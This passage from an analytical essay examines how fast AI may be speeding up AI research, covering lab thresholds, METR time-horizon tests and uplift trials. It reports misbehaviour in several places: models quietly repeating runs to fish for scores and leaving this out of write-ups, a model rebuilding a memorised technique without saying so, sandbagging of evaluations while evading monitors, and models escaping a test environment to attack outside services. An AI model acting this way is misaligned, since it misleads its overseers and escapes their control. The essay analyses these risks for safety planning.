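| d is always 1 year's worth | 4.3 months | 2.2 months | 6.5x |
| d is always 3 years' worth | 13 months | 6.5 months | 2.6x |
| d starts at 1 and doubles whenever the pace doubles | 8.7 months | 8.7 months | 3.1x |
| A fifth of the work never speeds up | 10.5 months | Never | 3.1x |

Anthropic's Risk Reports come out every three to six months. Suppose one appears on the day the pace reaches double. In the first case in the table, the pace would be about 3.1 three months later and 6.5 six months later, so on the slower schedule the whole step from double to quadruple would fall between two reports. If d is 3, the company would publish at least two reports during that step, which is workable warning for revising tests. That is still less than the eighteen months that protecting a model from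 a hostile state might take.

A bottleneck that matters only at a high pace would not slow this first step. If chips cap the pace at ten times the old one, it can still rise from two times to four times the old pace in about four months.

Nobody knows d, but two estimates give an idea of it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated from METR's findings that in November AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have without AI's help. In one run of their model, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also assumed a figure of 1.2 for May. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months implies a d of about 1.4, and going from double to quadruple speed would then take six months. This estimate is sensitive to the November figure. If that were 1.4 instead of 1.7, d would be about 2.9 and the same step would take just over a year.

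Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year is at the fast end of this range. In the formula, the pace grows without limit within a year of doubling only if d is below about 1.4, which is close to the value implied by the AI Futures Project's two figures. If d is 3, the year after the doubling brings about 2.7 years of progress at the old pace, so superintelligence could arrive within that year only if it was already less than three years away at the old pace. The extrapolation is a reasonable warning about what could happen, but small changes in uncertain inputs can move the date by years.

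### How measurement uses up the warning

These lead times start on the day the pace doubles. No company will recognize that day when it comes, because it has to average its pace over some period, and the average lags behind an accelerating pace.

Suppose a company compares its average pace of progress over the past twelve months with its pace in an ordinary year. If d is 1, the average doubles only when the current pace is already 4.3 times the old one. With a six-month average, the current pace would be about 2.9 times the old one at that point. If d is 3, a twelve-month average would double when the current pace was about 2.5 times the old one. Long averages are therefore safe only if the acceleration is slow, and the company doesn't yet know whether it is.

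People then have to examine the measurement and agree on what it means. If Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's threshold, as METR thought plausible, Anthropic declared the crossing nearly four months late, on 10 November. With d = 1, that delay is almost as long as the whole step from double to quadruple.

OpenAI's lagging indicator, a fivefold pace that lasts for several months, deliberately includes such a delay. If "several" means four, the company will make as much progress during the confirmation period as it would in 20 months at the 2024 pace. The May 2026 critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* takes "several" to mean six months and estimates roughly three years of progress, though six months at five times the pace is 30 months, or two and a half years. But the critique also assumes, in OpenAI's favour, that the pace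 jumps straight to five and stays there, while its author expects it to continue to ten or twenty.

Allowing for that makes the delay look worse. If d is 3, the pace would rise from five to about eight during the four months, and the company would make 25 months' worth of progress. The pace would already have taken 16 months to rise from double to five, so OpenAI would declare its Critical level about 20 months after the pace doubled. If d is 1, the formula breaks down three and a half months after the pace reaches five, because the pace becomes infinite, and OpenAI would still be confirming the indicator at that point. A rule like this is a poor basis for preparing for a takeoff, though it can establish that one has happened.

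OpenAI's leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, could in principle come sooner. The critique dismisses it because it applies only once a model is better at AI research than the best people. This is a little harsh, since a laboratory still needs time to put such an agent to work, and chip shortages could delay its effects further. But the indicator comes after the stage at which AI matches good researchers, and that stage could already bring a large speed-up.

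The critique's proposed halt at a two-month time horizon could take effect before the whole laboratory speeds up. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs without AI to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, would accept. In May, with the time horizon doubling about every three and a half months, the critique estimated that this would leave about two years to prepare. That estimate assumes a steady trend. If AI speeds up its own development, the time horizon will double faster, leaving less time to prepare.

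The shortage of test tasks that are long enough may also persist. Earlier in 2026, Cotra warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that METR might struggle to create them through the end of the year. The critique concedes that the two-month figure is somewhat arbitrary but says a concrete commitment is more important. The proposal is still better than OpenAI's wording in one respect, because an evaluator who runs out of hard tasks knows that the threshold is getting closer.

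### Looking for earlier signs

A lower threshold would give more warning. If Anthropic's threshold were 1.5 times the old pace instead of double, it would be crossed 2.9 months earlier with d = 1 and 8.7 months earlier with d = 3. But a company would struggle to tell whether it had crossed the lower threshold, so there would be many false alarms. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up at Anthropic were anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The critique of OpenAI's threshold gives another example of this uncertainty. Better methods of pre-training (the first and largest stage of building a language model) steadily reduce the computation needed for a given result. This is one of the best-measured trends in the field, but the 95% confidence interval for its pace runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range.

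Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, tries to address this by separating the danger from the warning. The danger level is AI that could make software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. If better methods had been halving the computation needed for a training run each year, they would instead cut it to an eighth each year. Davidson compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a year without more computation, and estimates that reaching this level would probably require AI to automate more than three quarters of AI research tasks.

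The first warning sign is three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, when AI is plausibly the cause. The long period guards against a lucky run of discoveries. If AI is very likely the cause, luck is less of a worry, and one year's worth of progress in six months is enough. Companies would measure their progress every two months.

Applying the formula to both versions, this time for software progress alone, shows how much warning the more cautious one loses. Suppose the pace starts to rise from its old level with d = 1. By the time a company has made three years' worth of progress in 18 months, its pace will be about 6.6, more than twice Davidson's danger level. The six-month version is triggered at 2.9, only just in time. If d is 3, the 18-month version is triggered at 2.9 and the six-month version at 2.2. The six-month version is clearly the better alarm, although it depends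 on being confident about the cause.

Davidson recognised that this sign would fail if progress accelerated suddenly, so he added another, based on tasks. A company might set its models ten AI research tasks to complete on their own. If a model cannot do five of them, the company can argue that the model won't accelerate progress much. The test only has to be easy enough that a model able to triple the pace of progress could not plausibly fail it, so the company does not have to measure the speed-up itself. When a model passes, the company makes the tasks harder, until it reaches a set that it has promised to treat as a reason to pause.

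If the company thinks a model that passed this last set of tasks is harmless, Davidson suggests giving it to a few employees and running a randomised trial of how much it helps them. A company that then decides to carry on should reconsider every month for six months. Otherwise it should stay paused until it has protections in place, including security against theft by a well-resourced state and an outside organisation that approves any decision to speed up AI development. This design is more useful than a single number because a company learns something every time it has to replace the tasks. But it works only if people can write tasks that models fail for the right reasons, and tasks that test judgement are the hardest to write.

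Toner and colleagues describe AI research as a ladder whose rungs, from bottom to top, are engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting the direction of research. They warn that there may be little evidence about the top of the ladder until shortly before full automation. They suggest timing how long models take to get from one rung to the next, which at least gives a forecast of when models will reach the top.

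Anthropic can also gain time by acting on an expected doubling, but only if its forecasts are good, and recent ones by well-informed outsiders were not. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Less than three months before METR published its findings, the most aggressive forecast at the AI Futures Project put the probability of AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November below 4%. Anthropic should do better because it has private data that these forecasters lacked, but their errors suggest that it should not count on predicting a doubling.

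### Why experts still disagree

People who disagree about takeoff often have different pictures of how AI research works. Toner and colleagues found four such pictures at their workshop in July 2025. In the explosion model, AI automates more and more of the work, and its contribution rises from a small boost to ten, a hundred and then a thousand times what people could do alone. In the fizzle model, automation also spreads, but extra research effort adds so little that capabilities level off early. In the Amdahl's law model, people remain essential for tasks that AI can't do. In the expanding pie model, which draws on the work of the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, research keeps turning up new kinds of work that only people can do, so progress may be very fast with people still central to it.

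A company could reach double its old pace under any of these models, so seeing it do so would not show which one is right. Toner and colleagues expected new data to leave much of the disagreement intact. Someone who expects an explosion can treat each obstacle as temporary, while a sceptic can say that AI has automated the easy tasks and the hard ones are still to come. If no bottleneck has appeared, there may be none, or it may not matter yet.

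The evidence from Anthropic did change some minds, though. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They reach this date by extending the recent trend in how well models choose what to research, even assuming no further acceleration. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, a lead time of three to about twenty months from Anthropic's declaration. The podcaster and writer Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast even more. Earlier this year he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects it by 2030.

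METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* started from the view that agents might match human researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade" if trends held. It also noted that in some economic models, automation compresses many years of progress into months.

Tadepalli, who had at first endorsed the conclusion that AI was behind most of Anthropic's acceleration, thinks people have moved too quickly. METR's evidence is about automating AI research. Getting from there to AI that beats experts in every field may require data from outside AI companies, and measurements inside Anthropic can't show how hard that data is to get. Tadepalli also thinks Google DeepMind's recent recovery is evidence against a runaway leader, since the company caught up in public models while its research automation results looked more modest than Anthropic's. This is only moderate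 evidence, because DeepMind's internal models may still be behind. The first objection is much stronger, and the AI Futures Project's forecast leaves room for a gap between automating AI research and automating other work. Its members all think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, but they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at only 35 to 65%.

Some sceptics would want different evidence. *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan* summarises a 2025 debate in which Cotra asked Narayanan, a computer scientist, to imagine seeing inside AI companies and finding that they let AI systems lead teams, handle procurement and move large sums of money. Narayanan said that this would substantially change his views. Cotra's examples did not include a doubled pace or a high score on research tasks. For someone who shares Narayanan's view, a company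 could cross its research automation threshold without providing much evidence of how suddenly AI will affect the rest of the world.

The remaining gap is smaller than it sounds. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both agree that the world needs a plan, and 20% is easily enough to justify a threshold that gives early warning. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a more extreme prediction by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. If Christiano is right, a threshold first declared in November came too late for most of the preparations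 companies have in mind.

### When the pace is the wrong thing to watch

Even a perfectly timed finding about the pace of progress would be useful only if the pace reliably indicates whether people can foresee the next models' hazards. It might not, for two reasons.

Hazards could become hard to foresee even if AI progresses at an ordinary pace. IFP, a US think tank, describes the release of Claude Mythos as a significant jump in the cybersecurity abilities of leading models. It also says that, as of August 2026, independent benchmarking by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in AI progress, although Anthropic's own benchmarking did. A broad index averages many abilities, so one dangerous ability can improve sharply while the average barely moves. In July, according to IFP, unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a test environment, took over one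 of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. A company that tracked only its overall pace of progress could miss both a jump in one ability and unexpected behaviour of this kind.

IFP also raises the possibility that full automation will only sustain the present trend, an extreme version of the steady-pace case Anthropic addressed in July. The acceleration test would then stay unmet while people lost track of how the company was building its models. Anthropic's replacement test covers this case because it depends on who could do the work, not how fast it goes. It would be a mistake for a company to drop the replacement test on the grounds that the acceleration test seems closer to the real concern.

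The opposite error occurs when faster progress meets the threshold without bringing new kinds of hazard. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like this can speed up progress without AI doing the research, and the gain need not lead to further gains. Anthropic's conditions about cause and further acceleration should exclude most such cases, if the company can identify the cause.

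A real research takeoff could also stay narrow for a while. Toner and colleagues point out that AI systems might be excellent at AI research yet need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error, before they could do much in biology or manufacturing. Governments would then have some time after AI research was automated before the effects reached other fields. How much time depends partly on how well the systems learn from small amounts of data, which Toner and colleagues recommend measuring. The time would probably be shortest in cybersecurity, because the coding skills that make a model useful for AI research are also useful for breaking into computers.

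## Testing whether a model can do AI research

A company can test a model's abilities before its staff start working with it, so a threshold based on ability could give warning before the pace of progress changes. Anthropic's replacement test and OpenAI's superhuman research agent are thresholds of this kind. To test whether a model has reached one, evaluators collect tasks from AI research, decide how to score each one and pay skilled people to do the same tasks under the same conditions. They run the model on each task several times and compare its scores with the people's. Then they have to infer from a few dozen tasks whether the model could do a whole job.

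As with the software tasks in Anthropic's 2024 policy, failing a test is stronger evidence about a model's ability to do AI research than passing one. Tests are therefore most useful for showing that a threshold is still far away, which they can no longer do once models pass them.

### Tasks with a clear score

Some research tasks aim to improve a single number. One is Anthropic's test of training code, in which Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up. A public equivalent is the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. For *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the AI company Prime Intellect had 18 models work alone on the optimizer, the part of the training code that adjusts the small model as it learns. Each agent changed the code, trained the small model, checked whether the score had improved and tried again. The table shows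 what share of the gap between the starting code and the human record each of four models closed, with the 24-hour scores converted to the same scale.

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed in total | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |

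A low score may just mean that the test was short or badly set up. A one-day test would have shown only half of what Fable 5 could do. The software that connects a model to its tools also matters. Kimi K3 closed 52% of the gap with Prime Intellect's agent software, but 46% in a longer run with Kimi's own.

Engineering tasks are also fairly easy to score. The model gets code with a fault or a missing feature, and automatic checks show whether its changes work. Companies can also test models on their own daily work. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined where coding agents help its researchers and where their performance is still uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding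 tasks for inference (running a trained model).

These figures come from real work, so they are more relevant than results on puzzles, although OpenAI chose the categories and did the grading. The differences between them are more informative than an average. A laboratory could automate most of its monitoring and still need nearly all its inference engineers, and under Amdahl's law their work would limit how much the whole laboratory could speed up.

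### Research from start to finish

In a replication test, the model gets a published paper and has to write the code, run the experiments and reproduce the results. Graders mark each part against a checklist. This tests whether the model can carry out somebody else's idea, which is a large part of research, but not whether it can come up with one.

Evaluators can test whether a model can come up with research ideas by giving it a problem and withholding the solution. According to the reference page *METR*, an early version of Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine learning task, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. An experienced research engineer would have needed several days to a week to come up with these insights, implement them and test them. But the early Mythos Preview was bad at telling good ideas from poor ones, tested its hypotheses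 too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

The most demanding public test is InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe for Epoch AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new post-training technique, a way to improve a language model after its first and largest stage of training. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips used for AI) and no internet access. They compared the results with a recent human invention, absent from both models' training data, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

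On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains that broke the task's rules. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Fable 5 had closed 82% of the gap in the speedrun, where it worked on a narrow piece of code and could measure its progress after each attempt. In InnovationEval, it had to choose a direction and decide, from a limited number of experiments, whether to continue. This suggests that a high score on a task with a clear metric is weak evidence that a model can run a research project.

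InnovationEval is harsh in that it compares the models with a human technique that succeeded and that somebody thought worth publishing. Most ideas that researchers try never get that far, so a typical researcher with the same budget might also have found nothing useful. The evaluation also included only one task. The results are good evidence that these models could not match a strong human project, but weaker evidence that they were worse than an average researcher.

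Owen and Bye's findings about honesty are harder to dismiss. When the models got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up did not mention its repeats. People therefore had to check every result, and checking is already a bottleneck at AI companies.

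By the time Owen and Bye finished, the human paper was probably in the training data of newer models. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique from memory, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Even with the answer available, no model matched the original result, so carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck too. Such a test also becomes outdated quickly, because evaluators need a new one once the paper is in the training data.

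### Time horizons

METR's time horizon puts many different tasks on one scale, which is how long they take a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, professionals with about five years' experience do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times (for four hours and nine hours, this is six). It runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

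p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the agent completes 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. On the same curve, the chance of success reaches 99% only for tasks of about ten minutes. An automated laboratory would need either much more reliable agents or a good way of catching their mistakes.

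The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people. The 50% figure also averages over a lot of variation between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is about 2.7 doublings above the bottom. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that recent models' horizons were doubling about every three and a half months. At that rate, the interval covers more than nine months of progress. In the previous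 section's fast case, a company's pace would go from double to quadruple in less than half that time.

The trend is more reliable than any single measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and including failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. This is a problem for any threshold set at a particular horizon, such as the two-month one proposed in the critique of OpenAI's policy. A measured horizon of two months could be anything from less than four weeks to more than four months.

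The same proportional increase in a model's time horizon can be harder at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Current models have horizons well above the two-to-30-minute range, where difficulty rises more evenly with human time, so Fithian's correction changes the historical trend more than the estimates for current models.

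A bigger concern is that most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. The human completion times also come from people who have never seen the code. Someone who works with it every day would usually be faster, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do two days of an experienced employee's work.

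### When the tests run out

Evaluators call a test saturated when models do so well that the test can no longer distinguish between them or put an upper bound on their abilities. In May, METR added a warning to its page that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In the collection that METR (2026) expanded in January, only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. Measurements of both model and human performance are therefore uncertain for the longest tasks.

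Making the tasks longer is expensive. If METR wanted 20 tasks that each take two months, with three people attempting each one, it would need 120 months, or ten years, of skilled work. The developer may replace the model being tested before the people have finished. Estimating the times is much cheaper, but then nobody has checked that a person can do the task in that time.

METR published its next update on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". METR added more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement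 than at coding.

One of the new tasks was to design an evaluation of AI models, which is what METR itself does. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result is better evidence of whether models can do AI research, since designing a good evaluation takes much the same skill as designing a good experiment. Scoring philosophical arguments is less like AI research, though it does test whether a model can recognise sound reasoning when no automatic check exists.

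A plausible reason for the gap is that developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer immediately. It may take months to find out whether a new research direction is any good. Models could therefore keep improving quickly on tasks that evaluators can easily score while their judgement improves more slowly. It would be risky to rely on this gap lasting, because developers have a strong incentive to find ways to train judgement too.

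When an unreleased model saturates its tests, METR can still report what the model does well and badly. The June tests could not establish an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5, but METR found that the model solved some tasks that no public model it had evaluated had solved, and that it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a separate open-ended research task, Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

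By September, METR was relying mainly on evidence from the developer. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used scores that Anthropic supplied on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, and an interview with an Anthropic employee. It added only a few tests of its own, including a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with extra constraints and an open-ended research task called Sunlight, in which an agent investigates a question and writes a report. The benchmark scores cover far more than METR could have tested in its ten business days of access, but the evidence is less independent than before.

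The evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November, gives METR's conclusions as of 23 September. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with looser restrictions on some subjects. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on the model's speedrun results and information from Anthropic. METR also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D, but was uncertain about this.

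These conclusions are consistent, since a model can get much better at tasks with a clear score while still lacking the judgement to run a project. But they do not settle whether Mythos 5.2 crossed Anthropic's threshold, because a faster pace of progress can also cross it. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR stated that this work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries before METR approved the final text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

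Developers' own tests have the same problem. The software tasks of two to eight hours that Anthropic adopted as a checkpoint in 2024 are too short to test a model with a horizon of 16 hours or more. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 includes tests for High self-improvement, but GPT-6.2 Astra has already reached that level, so passing them again gives no further warning. Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon includes a possible alternative, data on how AI performs in real work inside the company. Such measurements are harder to saturate because staff can always give the agents more difficult work, but they are also harder for outsiders to repeat.

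### What the tests leave out

Most tests give the model a problem that someone has already chosen. A large part of a senior researcher's job is deciding which problem is worth a month of computing time, and a wrong choice may not become obvious until the month is over. The test in which models proposed next steps for Anthropic's researchers comes closer to testing this skill, but it covers single decisions within projects that people had already started.

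Models also have trouble judging how new or important their results are. In an exercise that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic asked teams of specialists to use Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology problems. It found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and overrated minor variations on existing work. Owen and Bye found the same weakness in machine learning, where both models exaggerated the originality of methods that contributed little.

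Tests can also underestimate AI. An AI company can run thousands of agents for months, pick the best results and spend heavily on each attempt. Owen and Bye gave each model a few thousand dollars' worth of chip time for a whole project, while Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers run up coding-agent bills as high as $23,000 in a single day. The first figure covers chips for experiments and the second covers the agents themselves, but they give an idea of how much bigger a company's budget is. More time and money can change a result, as when Fable 5's speedrun score doubled after its first day. A model that fails on an outsider's budget might therefore succeed on its developer's, which weakens even the safer inference, that a model lacks an ability if it fails the test.

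Comparisons with real work, however, suggest that benchmarks overstate what models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The figures extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap arises because task length is measured by how long a person takes, and employees who know the code work faster than outsiders. If an employee needs four hours for a task that takes an outsider 16, that explains a factor of four and leaves a factor of about eight for OpenAI. Naam also estimated the benchmark figures from a general index of AI ability rather than measuring these models directly on long tasks. Even so, the gap is large enough that a benchmark horizon should not be used as a measure of what a model can do in a company.

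Human help explains some of the remaining confusion. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, its agents were completing fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. Both can be true because agents can complete much longer projects when a person sets the task clearly and corrects them along the way. A threshold for replacing researchers has to specify how much human help is allowed.

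### When a model holds back

All these methods depend on the model trying. A model that deliberately does worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging, can appear to lack an ability it has. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model could sandbag evaluations undetected when the company pushed it to evade its monitors. Astra was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information there.

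This shows what Astra could do under pressure from its testers, but it doesn't show that Astra sandbags on its own. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But monitors that miss sandbagging in an experiment could also miss it in ordinary testing, so a lack of alerts is weak evidence that a model is doing its best.

Hidden underperformance undermines the most useful thing a test can do for a research automation threshold, which is to rule an ability out. Suppose a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it completes 15% of a set of research tasks. If a model could complete 20% but holds back and completes 10%, the company would conclude that it doesn't need those safeguards yet.

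A model might also hold back on only some kinds of work. For example, it could do worse on a coding task described as safety research than on the same task described as research to make models more capable. An evaluator who used only the first description would underestimate the model. Threshold tests are themselves safety evaluations, so the same could happen if a model recognised one as such.

Evaluators can respond by presenting the same task in several ways and using the best score as the measure of ability. They can also compare test scores with the model's ordinary work. If a model fails a debugging test but fixes similar bugs for staff every day, either the test is flawed or the model isn't making a full effort on it. Neither check helps much if a model holds back on every task, but that would make it less useful to the company, whose researchers would have a good chance of noticing.

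## Measuring how much AI speeds up researchers

How much a model helps researchers depends on what they do with it, so test scores are not enough to measure that help. Evaluators have also run trials, surveyed people who use AI, and made estimates from how much code those people produce. The results differ widely. In METR's first trial, experienced developers were slower with AI. Anthropic's staff reported gains of about 2x in late 2025, 4x in March 2026 and about 12x this autumn. AI improved a lot over that time, but much of the gap exists because the trials and surveys measured different things.

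### Four measures of one week's work

Suppose a researcher works without AI for 36 hours of a 40-hour week. In the other four hours, the researcher uses AI to build a website for displaying data, which would have taken 120 hours by hand.

AI made that task 30 times faster. Without AI, the whole week's work would have taken 156 hours, or 3.9 times as long. The researcher might have produced five times the usual amount of code. But if the website is only a little more useful than what the researcher would otherwise have done in those four hours, the value of the week's work has risen by perhaps 5%. Researcher uplift is then about 1.05x, because someone working 5% faster without AI would have achieved as much. METR uses a similar example to explain why it expects estimates of speed to be higher than estimates of value.

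Value and uplift can also differ. If experiments have to wait for chips, a researcher who works four times as fast might only produce twice as much value. In that case, AI that doubles the value of a researcher's work has provided an uplift of 4x.

Cotra describes a 10x uplift as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. Hiring ten times as many researchers would not have the same effect, because people have to coordinate and some steps have to wait for others. A company whose AI does 90% of the work by some measures may also have much less than a 10x uplift.

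### What the trials found

METR's 2025 trial measured time saved on tasks. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed jobs they needed to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The jobs where AI was allowed took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The tools dated from February to June 2025, so the measured slowdown is out of date. But the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, overestimating their speed by a factor of about 1.4, and this error still matters for interpreting surveys. If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error in March, their 4x would be 2.8x.

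METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change in time.

The bigger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains that some refused to take part, which probably made the measured gain too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

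Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take ten hours each by hand and 9.5 with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If the developer keeps the last task out of the trial, the trial measures a 5% saving, while the saving across all ten tasks is about 20%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and estimates an overall speed-up of 6%. The estimate rises to 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and to 25% for the developer who gained most. So there was no large gain hidden among the tasks that developers submitted, though there could have been one among those they held back.

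METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models materially speed developers up, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. Some developers now run several agents at once, for example, and can't say how long each task took. A trial like this would also slow an AI company's research considerably. If uplift were 4x, researchers who did half their tasks without AI would need two and a half months to finish what they could do in one month with it.

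METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script (code that trains an existing model further) run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 users matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8x. Participants could not choose easier tasks, and the method can be repeated with every new model. But the study compares two models, so the total gain from AI also depends on how much Opus 4.6 was already helping. Models also do best on work with a clear score, such as making a script faster.

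An accidental experiment showed much less benefit from a better model. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) summarises a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard about the US export-control order that switched off Fable 5 on 12 June. For about two and a half weeks, developers who had used it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly went back to Opus 4.8, but they merged code at almost the same rate. Starting to use a coding agent had made a far bigger difference than switching to a better model.

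Two and a half weeks is a short period, and merged work is a rough measure of value. Developers probably used Fable 5 to start some of the code they merged in late June. The older model in this comparison was also more recent than the one in METR's pilot, so we would expect a smaller difference. Even so, the finding is a reason not to multiply the gains from successive models on a single task and treat the product as researcher uplift.

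Finished work may also take a long time to increase. Anthropic randomly picked 400 social scientists to receive Claude Code free for two months (*Can coding agents accelerate social science?*, 2026). Over six months, they started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but finished no more papers. Six months is a short time for a paper, and many in the control group also used AI, with 35% using it for analysis compared with 42% of those given free access. The trial is therefore weak evidence about total uplift, but it shows that the number of projects started can rise while the number of papers finished stays the same.

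### What people report

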